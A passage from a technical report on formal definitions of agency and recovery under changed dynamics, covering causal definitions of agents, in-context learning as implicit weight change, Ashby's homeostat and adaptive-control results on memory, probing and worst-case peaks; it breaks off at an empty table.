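Leike and Hutter consider such weights unnatural, but they note that an earlier attempt to identify a natural reference machine had failed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. An engineer with a particular use in mind has an easier task, because they can measure how often carpet, tile and ice occur in real buildings.

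### When two targets count as the same

The original definition concerns a single system, so its target is a subset of that system's states. If the environments in a family have different states, someone has to decide which targets correspond across environments.

Suppose a controller heats buildings. In a building with one room, "the average temperature is 20 degrees" and "every room is at 20 degrees" describe the same target. In a building with two rooms, temperatures of 15 and 25 satisfy the first description but not the second. If the controller brings the two rooms to 15 and 25, we can't tell from its record in one-room buildings whether it has kept the same target.

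One way to make the comparison exact is to choose a set of outcomes common to all the environments, and a map g_θ from the states of each environment to those outcomes. If G is the set of desired outcomes, the target in environment θ is

T_θ = all states x for which g_θ(x) is in G.

The maps need to be fixed before anyone sees where the system settles. Otherwise, any system that settles would pass the test. For example, a constant push makes the linear system settle at 2 instead of zero, but it would still pass if someone could then declare 2 the target in that environment.

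In ordinary engineering, the maps are often obvious. *Adaptive Control Theory* gives the example of a machine with three adjustable parameters. A controller succeeds if the machine's output follows a given signal with an average error below some tolerance. Every machine of this type has an output, so the target carries over directly from one machine to another. The article still describes the choice of equivalent tasks as arbitrary, though in practice natural similarities between machines usually settle it.

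In Legg and Hutter's measure, the agent's goal is always to maximize reward, and the environment determines what earns it. The goal therefore stays the same even when two environments have no states in common. But every environment must supply a reward signal. A ball in a valley receives no such signal, so the measure doesn't apply to the simplest optimizing systems unless something is added to them.

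An agent that represents its own goal has to solve the same problem internally. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a forum post, discusses "ontology crises", in which an agent has to redefine its goal for a new environment and may do so imperfectly. Such an agent could converge reliably in every environment, but not always on the same outcome.

### Does the verdict depend on the observer?

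Critics can reply that all these choices leave the verdict up to the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions depends on an arbitrary prior choice.

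We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Whether that is a meaningful goal depends on a further principle, such as whether the description helps to explain or predict what the thermostat does. Whether a policy is adaptive likewise depends on what we count as adaptation. A fixed rule such as u = −2x changes its action whenever the state changes, so it is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if we count only changes in how the policy responds to the same state.

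Abel and colleagues give a philosophical argument rather than a formal proof, but their point about adaptation is hard to deny. *Adaptive Control Theory* also accepts that every controller is adaptive in some sense. It adds that once people agree on a point of view, well-defined procedures can determine how adaptive a controller is. Similarly, people who agree on the family, weights and target, and accept the numbers in the table, must agree that R has the highest score.

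The original definition also requires such choices, as the dispute over how to measure a basin showed. Restating it over a family of environments adds more, but it also requires people to state assumptions about changed dynamics that they might otherwise leave out.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If one policy's basin contains another's in every environment, its family-wide basin is at least as large, and its probability of recovery from each start and its average share of starts that recover are at least as high. For example, a policy that recovers from places 1–10 on carpet and 1–4 on tile and ice does at least as well as P and R on all three measures, whatever the probabilities of the floors. This guarantee doesn't extend to Q, because Q recovers from more places on tile.

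Such comparisons require a limited family of environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any policy that seems inferior, there is an environment that rewards what it does and punishes its rival for acting differently. Every ranking of policies over all computable environments therefore depends on how those environments are weighted. Some rankings hold for any weights if the family is narrower, but only for the environments someone chose to include.

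## The view that agents are systems whose policy responds to changed mechanisms

A third view defines agency by how a system's policy responds to changed dynamics, rather than by where the system ends up. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would charge different prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

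The rock works perfectly, so watching it can't show that it isn't an agent. To show that, someone has to change the pipe or work out what would happen if they did. Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents in terms of experiments.

### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left.

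A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it arrives there and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is on the left. The probability is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

The mouse gets the cheese 30% of the time if it goes left and 70% if it goes right. If someone changes q to 0.1, these probabilities swap. A mouse that knows about the change goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time, while one that keeps going right gets it only 30%.

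Some changes give the mouse no reason to adapt. The advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so right is better when p and q are both above one half or both below it. If q falls only to 0.6, right is still better, at 0.55 to 0.45. If p falls to 0.25 and q to 0.1 at the same time, right gives 0.70 again. A mouse that keeps its policy in these cases may still be an agent.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish object-level variables from mechanism variables. Object-level variables describe a single run: which way the mouse chooses to go, where it ends up, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism for the mouse's position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for its choice is its policy. The environment's parameters θ are p and q.

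A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variables. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second even when everything else stays fixed. In the mouse's graph, arrows run from p and q to the policy.

An arrow into the policy doesn't by itself show that the mouse chooses for the sake of the cheese. An experimenter can test this by making the mouse land on a random side whichever way it goes. If it was choosing for the consequences, it now has no reason to respond to q. The experimenter can also make the cheese independent of the mouse's position. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

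Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. One assumption is that agents always respond optimally to a changed mechanism, which is hard for anything that learns by trial and error to satisfy.

### Changes before and after the mouse chooses its policy

The timing of a change determines whether an agent can adapt to it. A pre-policy intervention happens before the agent selects its policy, and the agent knows about it. A post-policy intervention happens afterwards, when it is too late to select a different one. In a mechanised causal graph, pre-policy interventions change mechanisms, and post-policy interventions change object-level variables.

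Suppose an experimenter repeatedly puts the mouse back in the middle square, and the mouse can learn only from earlier trials. If the experimenter changes q for every trial, that is a change of mechanism, and the experimenter measures the mouse's policy once its behaviour has settled. If the experimenter instead moves the mouse to the left in one later trial, that changes only an object-level variable, and the mouse has no chance to prepare.

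This test is easier to pass than the class view's. The mouse can know θ, or learn it over as many trials as it needs, before anyone examines its policy. A mouse that needs 10,000 trials to notice that the cheese has moved still passes, even if a real mouse couldn't survive that long without finding it. The policy can therefore differ for each θ, whereas the class view requires a single policy chosen before anyone knows θ.

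A system can also recover without adapting. In the linear example, the rule u = −2x recovers for a range of values of a, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same at a = 3.5, where it fails. The definition therefore can't replace the family-wide basin as a measure of how much change in the dynamics a system can withstand.

### Thermostats, frozen policies and their makers

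Suppose someone replaces the heater in a house with a device that cools. The existing thermostat switches the device on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat leaves it on. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling device, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

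Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Once training ends and engineers freeze the weights, most learned policies don't adapt to a change in what their actions do, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy. So the training process counts as an agent, while the learned policy generally doesn't. They justify counting the creation process by arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it.

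That is a reasonable explanation of why a thermostat seems to have a purpose, but it makes inherited agency very common. In the comments on a forum summary by zac_kenton (2022), also called *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey asks whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replies that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. He suggests reserving "proper agents" for systems that can adapt by themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite.

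The process that created a system matters for recovery only if it is still running. A company that monitors its robots and retrains them when customers change their floors is part of the closed loop, and its work can enlarge the basin. If the company has gone bankrupt, a robot stuck on a new carpet gets no help from it, even if the engineers would have trained the robot differently for that carpet.

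What counts as an agent also depends on which variables the modeller includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, which then gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, their procedure labels the blueprint as the decision. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the procedure labels the thermometer as the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Abel and colleagues cite this dependence in arguing that agency depends on an observer's frame.

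### Does a policy with memory change?

The definition is hardest to apply to a policy that has frozen weights but behaves differently because of what it has observed. Suppose engineers replace the mouse with a toy that runs a fixed program. The toy tries each direction ten times. From then on, it goes in whichever direction led to cheese more often, or right if the two are tied.

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, the toy settles on left with a probability of about 2%. With q = 0.1, the probability is about 95%. On trial 21, it stands in the same middle square in both cases and can't see the cheese, but it usually goes right when q = 0.9 and left when q = 0.1.

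If a policy maps the present state to an action, the toy's policy has changed from "go right" to "go left". But if a policy maps whole histories to actions, only the input has changed, since the program would go left after the same results whether q was 0.1 or 0.9.

Kenton and colleagues come closest to this case in an appendix about a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and observes a reward. They let the policy in the second round depend on the choice and reward in the first. They then remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph and merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. The resulting graph has an arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy, so the algorithm counts as an agent. By the same reasoning, the toy also counts as an agent, even though nobody can change its program.

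But the paper's formal definition of a policy also permits the opposite result. It treats a decision rule as a function of the information available at the decision. If this information includes the results of the first 20 trials, the rule on trial 21 is "go in the direction with more successes". That rule is the same for every q, so no arrow runs from q to the policy, and the toy by itself is not an agent.

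Carey's broader objection is that one must decide what counts as a policy before applying the definition to a physical system. Everitt answers that the appendix provides a natural way to decide, because in a repeated game the object-level variables determine the partition. This works only after someone has decided how long a round lasts. If each round is one trial, the toy adapts between rounds, but if each round is a run of 100 trials and the engineers clear the toy's memory between runs, it follows the same policy in every round.

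Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) give a general form of this ambiguity in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They define an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions, which they consider essentially the same as a policy. They prove that any agent in any environment behaves as if it were switching among the members of some other set of policies, and that infinitely many such sets exist. The toy, for example, can be described as switching between "always right" and "always left" until it settles on one.

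The theorem also covers agents that never seem to change. Suppose a mouse always goes right. Let policy A be "right on odd trials, left on even ones", and policy B the reverse. The mouse behaves exactly as if it followed A on odd trials and B on even ones, so we could say it changes its policy every trial. Saying that a system changes its policy is therefore uninformative until we specify which policies it might be switching among.

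A natural choice is the set of fixed rules, which depend only on the present state. Under this choice, the toy changes its policy, unlike u = −2x. But the result depends on what we include in the present state. If the toy kept its tally on a blackboard in the middle square, the tally would be part of the state it sees, and the same program would be a fixed rule.

### Changed weights or changed input

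Language models raise the same question, because they can learn a new pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights. In *Learning without training* (2025), Dherin, Munn and colleagues prove that changing the input can be exactly equivalent to changing the weights. They study a block of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In this block, an attention layer combines the current piece of text (the query) with the earlier text (the context), and the next layer multiplies the result by a weight matrix W.

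Let A be the attention layer's output for a query without the context, and let δ be the amount that the context adds to it. The block gives the same output if we remove the context and add the following matrix to W:

ΔW = W·δ·Aᵀ / ‖A‖².

Suppose W = 2, A = 3 and δ = 3, using single numbers in place of matrices. With the context, the layer computes 2 × (3 + 3) = 12. The formula gives ΔW = 2, so without the context the updated layer computes (2 + 2) × 3 = 12. An observer who sees only the output can't tell whether the input or the weight changed.

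The stored weights never actually change, which is why Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit. The change also depends on the query, so no single new set of weights reproduces the context's effect for every query. For example, if the context moves the attention output for another query from 5 to 6, the equivalent weight is 2.4 instead of 4. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to any position in the text and to more realistic transformer blocks.

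The equivalence doesn't show that language models are agents, because it holds for any prompt and any weights. Even an untrained network with random weights has an implicit weight change for every prompt, but the change needn't help it achieve anything. Evidence of adaptation has to come from how the model behaves when the consequences of its actions change.

A later paper, *Agency from a causal perspective*, counts learning from a prompt as adaptation. It is by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the original paper. It treats adaptation as a matter of degree and proposes measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. It also allows for changes of mechanism on different timescales. For example, a person who gets cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur. This approach suits systems with memory better than a yes-or-no verdict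 on a frozen policy. The toy adapts within 20 trials, while its engineers might take a month to write a new program.

The choice of description affects only whether we call the system an agent, not how well it recovers. The toy finds the cheese equally often whether we say that its policy changed or that its input did, and a memory-based controller has the same B(θ) either way.

### Finding the agent inside an optimizing system

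Kenton and colleagues also criticize the robust-convergence definition, which Flint (2020) proposed in *The ground of optimization*. They object that it doesn't specify which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint leaves this open deliberately. He argues that a tree doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, and compares looking for such a division to asking whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting". He instead measures how far a system can be divided this way, and a robot moving a vase can be divided further than a tree.

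Flint also proposes a property called retargetability, which a system has if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Kenton and colleagues doubt that this property can identify decisions, because intervening on almost any variable changes the distribution of outcomes.

His definition can answer part of this objection, because it requires more than a different outcome. Gluing the toy mouse to the left square changes how often it gets the cheese but doesn't retarget it, because the toy no longer recovers from anything. Flipping one sign in its program, so that it prefers the direction with fewer successes, does retarget it, because the toy then avoids the cheese as reliably as it used to find it.

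But the small change that retargets a system may lie outside the agent. If a robot reads the vase's destination from a card on the wall, changing one digit on the card retargets the whole system, although most people would count the card as part of the environment. Retargetability shows where the system's target is stored, which may not be where the system makes decisions. Kenton and colleagues' experiments are better for finding where it makes them, provided the modeller has chosen suitable variables.

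The two accounts also treat evolutionary origins differently. Flint accepts that natural selection may explain how a tree came to exist but denies that it drives that tree's growth. By Everitt's reasoning about reflexes, the tree inherits agency from evolution. Flint's boundary is more useful for predicting whether a tree will survive a drought next year, because evolution can't change that tree in time.

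## Whether memory achieves recovery that a fixed rule cannot

In the late 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that could recover from changes to its wiring as well as from pushes. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, describes four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The state is the magnets' angles, and the target is all the magnets at rest in the centre. Each unit sends the others a current proportional to its magnet's deviation from the centre, and the currents it receives turn its own magnet.

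The strength and direction of these connections determine whether a displaced magnet returns to the centre or moves further and further from it. The homeostat therefore has a slower process that changes the connections. When a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a rotary switch steps through new settings, which Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 390,625 combinations. Once a combination brings the magnets back, the relays open and the switches stop.

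In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The unit became unstable, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before it reached one that worked. In another test, he joined two magnets with a glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he hadn't thought of doing until after he had built the homeostat. The homeostat became unstable and then found a setting that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable again because the new setting depended on the fibre.

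*Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes the homeostat as a machine with a fast loop that works within one configuration and a slow loop that replaces the configuration only when the fast loop fails. If the slow loop's switch moved in proportion to the error, instead of only at a limit, the machine would keep jumping between basins.

The same arrangement works in the scalar system x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t). Suppose the policy is u = −2x until |x| exceeds 10, and u = −4x from then on. At a = 3.5, a state that starts at 1 grows by half at each step and reaches 11.4 after six steps. The policy then switches, and the state goes to −5.7, then 2.8, and on towards zero. The policy uses one bit of memory to record whether |x| has exceeded 10, so two runs can both be at x = 1 and get different actions if only one of them passed 10 earlier.

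### Inferring a from one step

The switching policy never estimates a, but estimating it is faster when there is no noise. A policy can do nothing for one step, divide the new state by the old one to get a, and then apply u = −a·x. At a = 3.5, a start of 1 goes to 3.5 and then to 0. The same policy brings every start to zero within two steps for every constant a, so its family-wide basin is the whole number line, however large the family.

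Now suppose that a changes to −3.5 while the state is at zero. The policy cannot detect the change, because a·0 is zero for every a. If a push then moves the state to 1, the policy applies −3.5 using its old estimate, and the state goes to −3.5 − 3.5 = −7, whereas with no action it would have gone only to −3.5.

If the policy recalculates a from this step, it gets (−7 + 3.5)/1 = −3.5 and brings the state to zero on the next step. If it keeps the old estimate, each step multiplies the state by −7, so −7 becomes 49 and then −343. A policy that identifies its environment only once is a fixed rule from then on, and it fails in the same way when the dynamics change.

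### How much a policy can do without identification

A family too varied for any rule u = −kx doesn't necessarily require identification, or even memory. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (2026) shows that one such rule can stabilize two scalar systems only if their values of a differ by less than 2, which is why no k stabilized both a = 1.5 and a = 3.5. Linear rules with memory can stabilize some pairs that differ by 2 or more, but not all of them.

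For 1.5 and 3.5, it is enough to remember the previous state. Let

u(t) = −2.5·x(t) − 0.9·x(t−1).

The closed loop is then x(t+1) = (a − 2.5)·x(t) − 0.9·x(t−1). By the standard stability test, it converges to zero if a − 2.5 is strictly between −1.9 and 1.9. The rule, which uses memory but does not estimate a, therefore works for every a between 0.6 and 4.4, a range of width 3.8, whereas a rule u = −kx covers a range of width 2.

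A nonlinear fixed rule can also handle both a = 1.5 and a = 3.5, because it can use the size of the state in place of memory. Let the rule be u = −kx, with k = 1.5 when 1 ≤ |x| < 2, k = 3.5 when 2 ≤ |x| < 4, and k continuing to alternate each time |x| doubles or halves. If k equals a, the next state is zero. Otherwise, the state doubles in size and enters the next band, where k does equal a. Every start therefore reaches zero within two steps under either value of a.

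But tiny disturbances can defeat this rule. At a = 3.5, a state that starts at 1 goes to 2, and without a disturbance the next step would take it to 0. If a disturbance moves the state from 2 to 1.99, the rule uses the wrong k again and the state goes to 3.98. A disturbance of 0.02 then moves it to 4, where the rule's k is also wrong. Disturbances no larger than 0.02 can continue this pattern and make the state grow without bound.

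*Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* (2026) confirms that nonlinear fixed rules can stabilize some families for which a standard method of designing linear fixed rules fails. It also proves that for some families, neither a nonlinear fixed rule nor a linear rule with memory is enough, even though each member can be stabilized separately. In general, a policy therefore needs both nonlinearity and memory.

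### Controls that may be reversed

The need for memory is easiest to prove for a system whose controls may be connected backwards. Let x change continuously according to

dx/dt = a·x + b·u,

where the policy knows neither a nor b. A positive u pushes x up if b is positive and down if b is negative.

Suppose a = 1 and b is either 1 or −1. No fixed rule whose action varies continuously with x can bring a positive start to zero in both cases. To get from a positive start to zero, the state has to pass through every value in between, and it can't be rising as it passes. If b = 1, this requires u to be at most −x at each of those values. If b = −1, it requires u to be at least x. A fixed rule has only one action for each x, so it fails in at least one of the two cases. (The rule with alternating bands avoids this problem because in discrete time the state can jump over the values in between.)

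Roger Nussbaum found a policy in 1983 that works for both signs. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, give it in the form

u = N(k)·x, with dk/dt = x².

Here k is the memory, and one suitable choice of N is k·sin(√k). While x isn't zero, k keeps increasing, so the gain N(k) alternates between positive and negative values in larger and larger swings. Eventually the gain has the right sign and is strong enough for long enough to bring x to zero, and k levels off. This works from every starting state, for every a and every nonzero b, without the policy estimating either.

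A policy can make the state converge from every start and still let it grow very large on the way. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a policy of a type proposed by Mårtensson, which also searches through possible gains. With a = 1 and b = −1, the state started at 1 and peaked at 300,000.

Fu and Barmish designed a policy that avoids such peaks when the possible systems form a suitably bounded set. The designer prepares a finite list of gains that includes at least one good gain for each possible system. The policy moves to the next gain whenever the output isn't shrinking fast enough. Fu and Barmish proved that the policy switches only finitely many times, and that the state shrinks exponentially and never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting size. The design resembles the homeostat, but it tries gains from a chosen list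 instead of random settings, and it switches without waiting for the state to reach an extreme.

### The exact price of not knowing a

Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, worked out how large a peak is unavoidable in the scalar system when disturbances continue throughout the run:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

The disturbance w can take any value from −1 to 1 at each step. The constant a lies between −Δ and Δ, but the policy doesn't receive its value. The state starts at zero, and a policy's score is the largest size the state can reach across all allowed values of a and w.

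A single rule u = −kx keeps the state bounded for the whole family only if Δ is below 1. The best choice is then k = 0, or no control, and disturbances can drive the state as far as 1/(1 − Δ), which is 10 at Δ = 0.9. Ho proved that with memory, the lowest peak any policy can guarantee is 1 + Δ, for every Δ. This peak is 1.9 at Δ = 0.9 and 101 at Δ = 100.

The policy that achieves this peak keeps track of an interval containing every value of a that fits the observations so far. Since the disturbance is at most 1 in size, each step from a nonzero state x(t) rules out every a that is further than 1/|x(t)| from

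(x(t+1) − u(t)) / x(t).

The policy removes those values, takes the midpoint m of the remaining interval, and applies u = −m·x.

Suppose Δ = 3 and the true value of a is also 3. The interval starts as −3 to 3, with midpoint 0. A disturbance moves the state from 0 to 1, which reveals nothing about a. Because the midpoint is still 0, the policy does nothing, and another disturbance of 1 takes the state to 3 + 1 = 4, the largest possible peak. No other value of a in the interval could have produced this state. This determines a exactly, and the state never exceeds 1 in size again.

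Suppose instead that the disturbance on the second step is −1. The state goes only to 2, so a could be anything from 1 to 3. The midpoint estimate, 2, can be off by 1, so the next state can be as large as 1·2 + 1 = 3. If it reaches 3, the policy again learns that a = 3.

The peak stays low because larger states are more informative. If the interval has length L, the midpoint is wrong by at most L/2, so the next state's size is at most L·|x|/2 + 1. Ho proved that L·|x| never exceeds 2Δ under this policy, so that size never exceeds Δ + 1.

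No policy can guarantee a peak below 1 + Δ, however much it remembers. At x = 0, a has no effect, so a disturbance can move the state at least 1 from zero without revealing anything about a. Whatever action the policy takes next, either a = Δ or a = −Δ pushes the state in the same direction. The state then ends up at least Δ from zero, and another disturbance can add 1. Choosing actions at random doesn't lower the expected peak below 1 + Δ either.

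All of this assumes that a stays constant. If a can change at every step, its sign can always be the one that reinforces the policy's action. With Δ = 3, the state can then grow at least as fast as 1, 4, 13, 40. Ho showed that a bound then exists only if Δ is below 1, where the state stays bounded even if the policy does nothing. Predictable changes are less of a problem. If a alternated between 3 and −3, for example, the pattern would stay constant, so a policy could learn it and cancel its effect.

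### Why probing costs more than it gains

Ho's optimal policy never experiments. Suppose Δ = 3 and a policy applies u = 1 as a probe when the state is zero. The policy learns nothing about a from this step, because a has no effect at zero, but a disturbance can add to the probe and take the state to 2 instead of 1. The next step can triple the state and add 1, for a peak of 7 instead of 4. That step does reveal a, but only once the state has reached the higher peak. In general, a probe of size η at zero raises the unavoidable peak to at least 1 + (1 + η)·Δ.

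Another common design is a policy that probes the system for a while, fixes its estimate of a, and then stops learning. Disturbances can cancel every probe of size up to 1 and hold the state at zero, so the policy may fix its estimate without learning anything about a. If Δ is at least 1, some value of a then makes the state grow without bound. Probes larger than 1 can overcome the disturbances, but a policy that uses them and then stops learning has a peak of at least 1 + 2Δ.

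Acting on the wrong part of the interval also raises the peak. A policy that always uses one end of the interval instead of the midpoint has a peak of at least 4Δ − 1, which is 11 at Δ = 3.

These results hold when a run is judged by its worst moment. Ho notes that probing can be optimal when the aim is instead to minimize total cost over a run, because later gains can then make up for a brief loss.

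The midpoint policy's caution can keep it from ever correcting a disturbance. Suppose Δ = 3 and a = 1, and one disturbance moves the state to 0.25, with none afterward. A step from 0.25 to 0.25 is consistent with every a from −3 to 5, so it rules out no possible value of a. The policy keeps doing nothing, and the state stays at 0.25 forever.

So the midpoint policy can fail to reach a target of exactly zero. A more reasonable target is a band slightly wider than −1 to 1, since disturbances can move the state to 1 even when the policy knows a. The midpoint policy settles into such a band. Each time the state lands outside it, the interval shrinks by more than half, and Ho showed that this can happen only finitely many times.

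### How uncertainty narrows the basin

Ho also calculated that if the run starts at a distance s of at least 1 from zero, the lowest peak any policy can guarantee is the larger of s and 1 + Δ·s.

To turn this into a basin width, suppose that the system fails permanently if |x| exceeds 10, as a walking robot fails if it leans too far. This report adds the failure limit to Ho's model. A start at distance s is then safe only if s and 1 + Δ·s are both at most 10. The table shows the largest starting distance that is safe for every a in the family and every sequence of disturbances.

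| Δ | Best rule of the form u = −kx | Best policy with memory | Policy that knows a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.95 | No safe start | 9.47 | 10 |
| 3 | No safe start | 3 | 10 |
| 9 | No safe start | 1 | 10 |

Up to Δ = 0.9, memory doesn't widen the basin, because doing nothing already keeps the state within 10. At Δ = 0.95, disturbances can drive the state towards 20 even under the best rule u = −kx, so that rule has no safe start, while a policy with memory keeps nearly the whole basin. (The comparison doesn't cover nonlinear fixed rules.)

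As Δ increases further, the basin with memory shrinks gradually, while a policy that is given a can start anywhere up to 10 because it can cancel a·x in one step. At Δ = 3, the basin is therefore 70% smaller when a is unknown. Above Δ = 9, no policy can guarantee safety when starting at zero or at any point of size 1 or more. Ho does not determine the exact peak for starts between 0 and 1.

With more state variables, the unavoidable peak is probably much higher. Ho conjectures that it grows roughly as Δⁿ for n variables, because disturbances can force about one large excursion in each direction.

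### Memory as a new source of failure

Memory widens the basin in some directions, but it can also accumulate errors. In Nussbaum's policy, k accumulates the square of the measured state. If the measurement is noisy, the squares keep adding up even when the true state is at zero, so k may never stop growing. The gain then keeps swinging and can return to values that destabilize the system. In a simulation of the policy by Fu and Barmish, starting at x = 5, measurement noise that never exceeded 0.25 destabilized the system. They warn that even arbitrarily small noise can do this if it persists.

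Fixed rules are less vulnerable to such noise. At a = 2.5, the rule u = −2x halves the state at each step, and a measurement error of up to 0.25 adds at most 0.5 to it, so the state ends up within about 1 of zero, however long the noise continues.

Small errors in the model can also defeat policies with memory. *An extension of the Georgiou-Smith example* (2014) recounts how Georgiou and Smith showed that Nussbaum's policy is not robust to fast dynamics that the model leaves out, such as a short lag in a motor. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1985), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues found that the adaptive algorithms of their day were vulnerable to both unmodelled fast dynamics and disturbances in the output.

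Ho's midpoint policy is vulnerable because its interval can only shrink. Suppose it has correctly narrowed a down to 3, and a then changes to −3. From x = 1, the policy applies −3, and the state can reach −3 − 3 − 1 = −7, compared with a peak of 4 when a is constant. No value in the interval fits this observation, so the policy cannot choose its next action unless its designer has added a way to reset it. Ho warns that rounding errors can also remove the true value of a from the interval when they are divided by a state very close to zero.

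Forgetting is a partial remedy for measurement noise. Fu and Barmish have their policy return to the start of its list of gains whenever it runs past the end. The state then settles into a region around zero that shrinks as the noise does, but the policy may go through bad gains again.

### A difference of degree or of kind

Memory arguably differs from a fixed rule only in degree, because its contents and θ can be added to x to form an enlarged state with a single basin. Adding memory then changes the basin's size and shape but not the definition of a basin.

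Ashby accepted this argument. The homeostat has one permanent pattern of behaviour, like an ordinary stable machine, if an observer counts the switch positions as well as the magnets. An observer who watches only the magnets sees it change from one pattern to another, apparently spontaneously. Di Paolo (2006) argues that the same machine can be seen either as a regulator or as something that has learned, because the line between variables and parameters is ambiguous. The rule with alternating bands also blurs this line, since it has no separate memory and records a failed attempt in the size of the state.

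Ashby also argued that a homeostat differs in kind from an ordinary autopilot. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that control roll. If someone connects the ailerons in reverse, an ordinary autopilot makes every roll worse and persists "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse, but only until the roll became large enough to move its switches. Ashby concluded that the homeostat's stability is of a higher order.

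His example shows that the two machines behave differently, but not that a better fixed rule would also have failed. The system with reversible controls proves this for continuous fixed rules. From any nonzero start, every such rule fails under at least one sign of b, however it is tuned, so its family-wide basin contains at most the point zero. Nussbaum's policy recovers from every start under both signs.

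The gap disappears if the policy is given b, because a fixed rule can then choose the right sign. The gap also depends on the family, since a fixed rule can handle both 1.5 and 3.5 in the scalar system without noise. Three conditions must therefore hold for memory to achieve recovery that a fixed rule cannot: the policy doesn't know θ, no single fixed rule works for the whole family, and θ stays constant or predictable for long enough that past observations are useful.

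The robust-convergence definition can describe such a system without a special clause for memory. But the basin under the current dynamics doesn't show whether a system has this ability. While the ailerons are connected correctly, the ordinary autopilot and the homeostat can correct the same rolls, so a test that only tilts the aircraft within that range can't distinguish them.

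## How much variation in dynamics any policy can handle

Memory widens the range of dynamics that one policy can cope with, but some families defeat every policy, however much it remembers or computes.

Linear systems without noise have no such limit. For any closed and bounded set of linear systems, each of which some linear rule can stabilize, *Robust Stabilization of Discrete-Time Linear Systems Requires Nonlinear Dynamic Feedback* proves that a single nonlinear policy with memory brings every system in the set to zero. Like Fu and Barmish's policy, it works through a finite list of gains, though a larger family may need a longer list. With noise, a wider range of *a* raises the peak in the scalar linear system, but the peak is still finite for any range.

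For nonlinear systems, *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism* (Guo, 2002) surveys theorems that apply to every rule for computing an action from everything observed so far, however much memory or computing power the rule uses. In most of these theorems, stabilizing a system means only keeping its state bounded or, when the noise is random, keeping the average of the state's square bounded. That is usually easier than bringing the state to a small target set.

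### An unknown multiplier

Suppose the state is a single number with the dynamics

x(t+1) = a·f(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t),

where w is random noise. The policy knows the function f, which grows like x^b for large x, but not the constant a. The critical value of b is 4. Below 4, a policy can estimate a by least squares, the standard method of fitting a value to noisy data, and cancel the estimated a·f(x). At 4 or above, every policy has some chance of letting the state run off to infinity faster than exponentially.

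Without noise there would be no limit, because a single step from a state where f isn't zero reveals a exactly. With noise, the estimate has an error. Liu and Li (2018), in *Is It Possible to Stabilize Discrete-Time Parameterized Uncertain Systems Growing Exponentially Fast?*, write the next state as that error times f(x), plus new noise. If the noise is about 1 in size, an observation made at the previous state x(t−1) determines a to within about 1/|x(t−1)|^b. While the state is growing, its next size is therefore roughly

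|x(t+1)| ≈ (|x(t)| / |x(t−1)|)^b.

The table follows this approximation from a state of 10 and then 100.

| b | Size of the state at successive steps |
|---|---|
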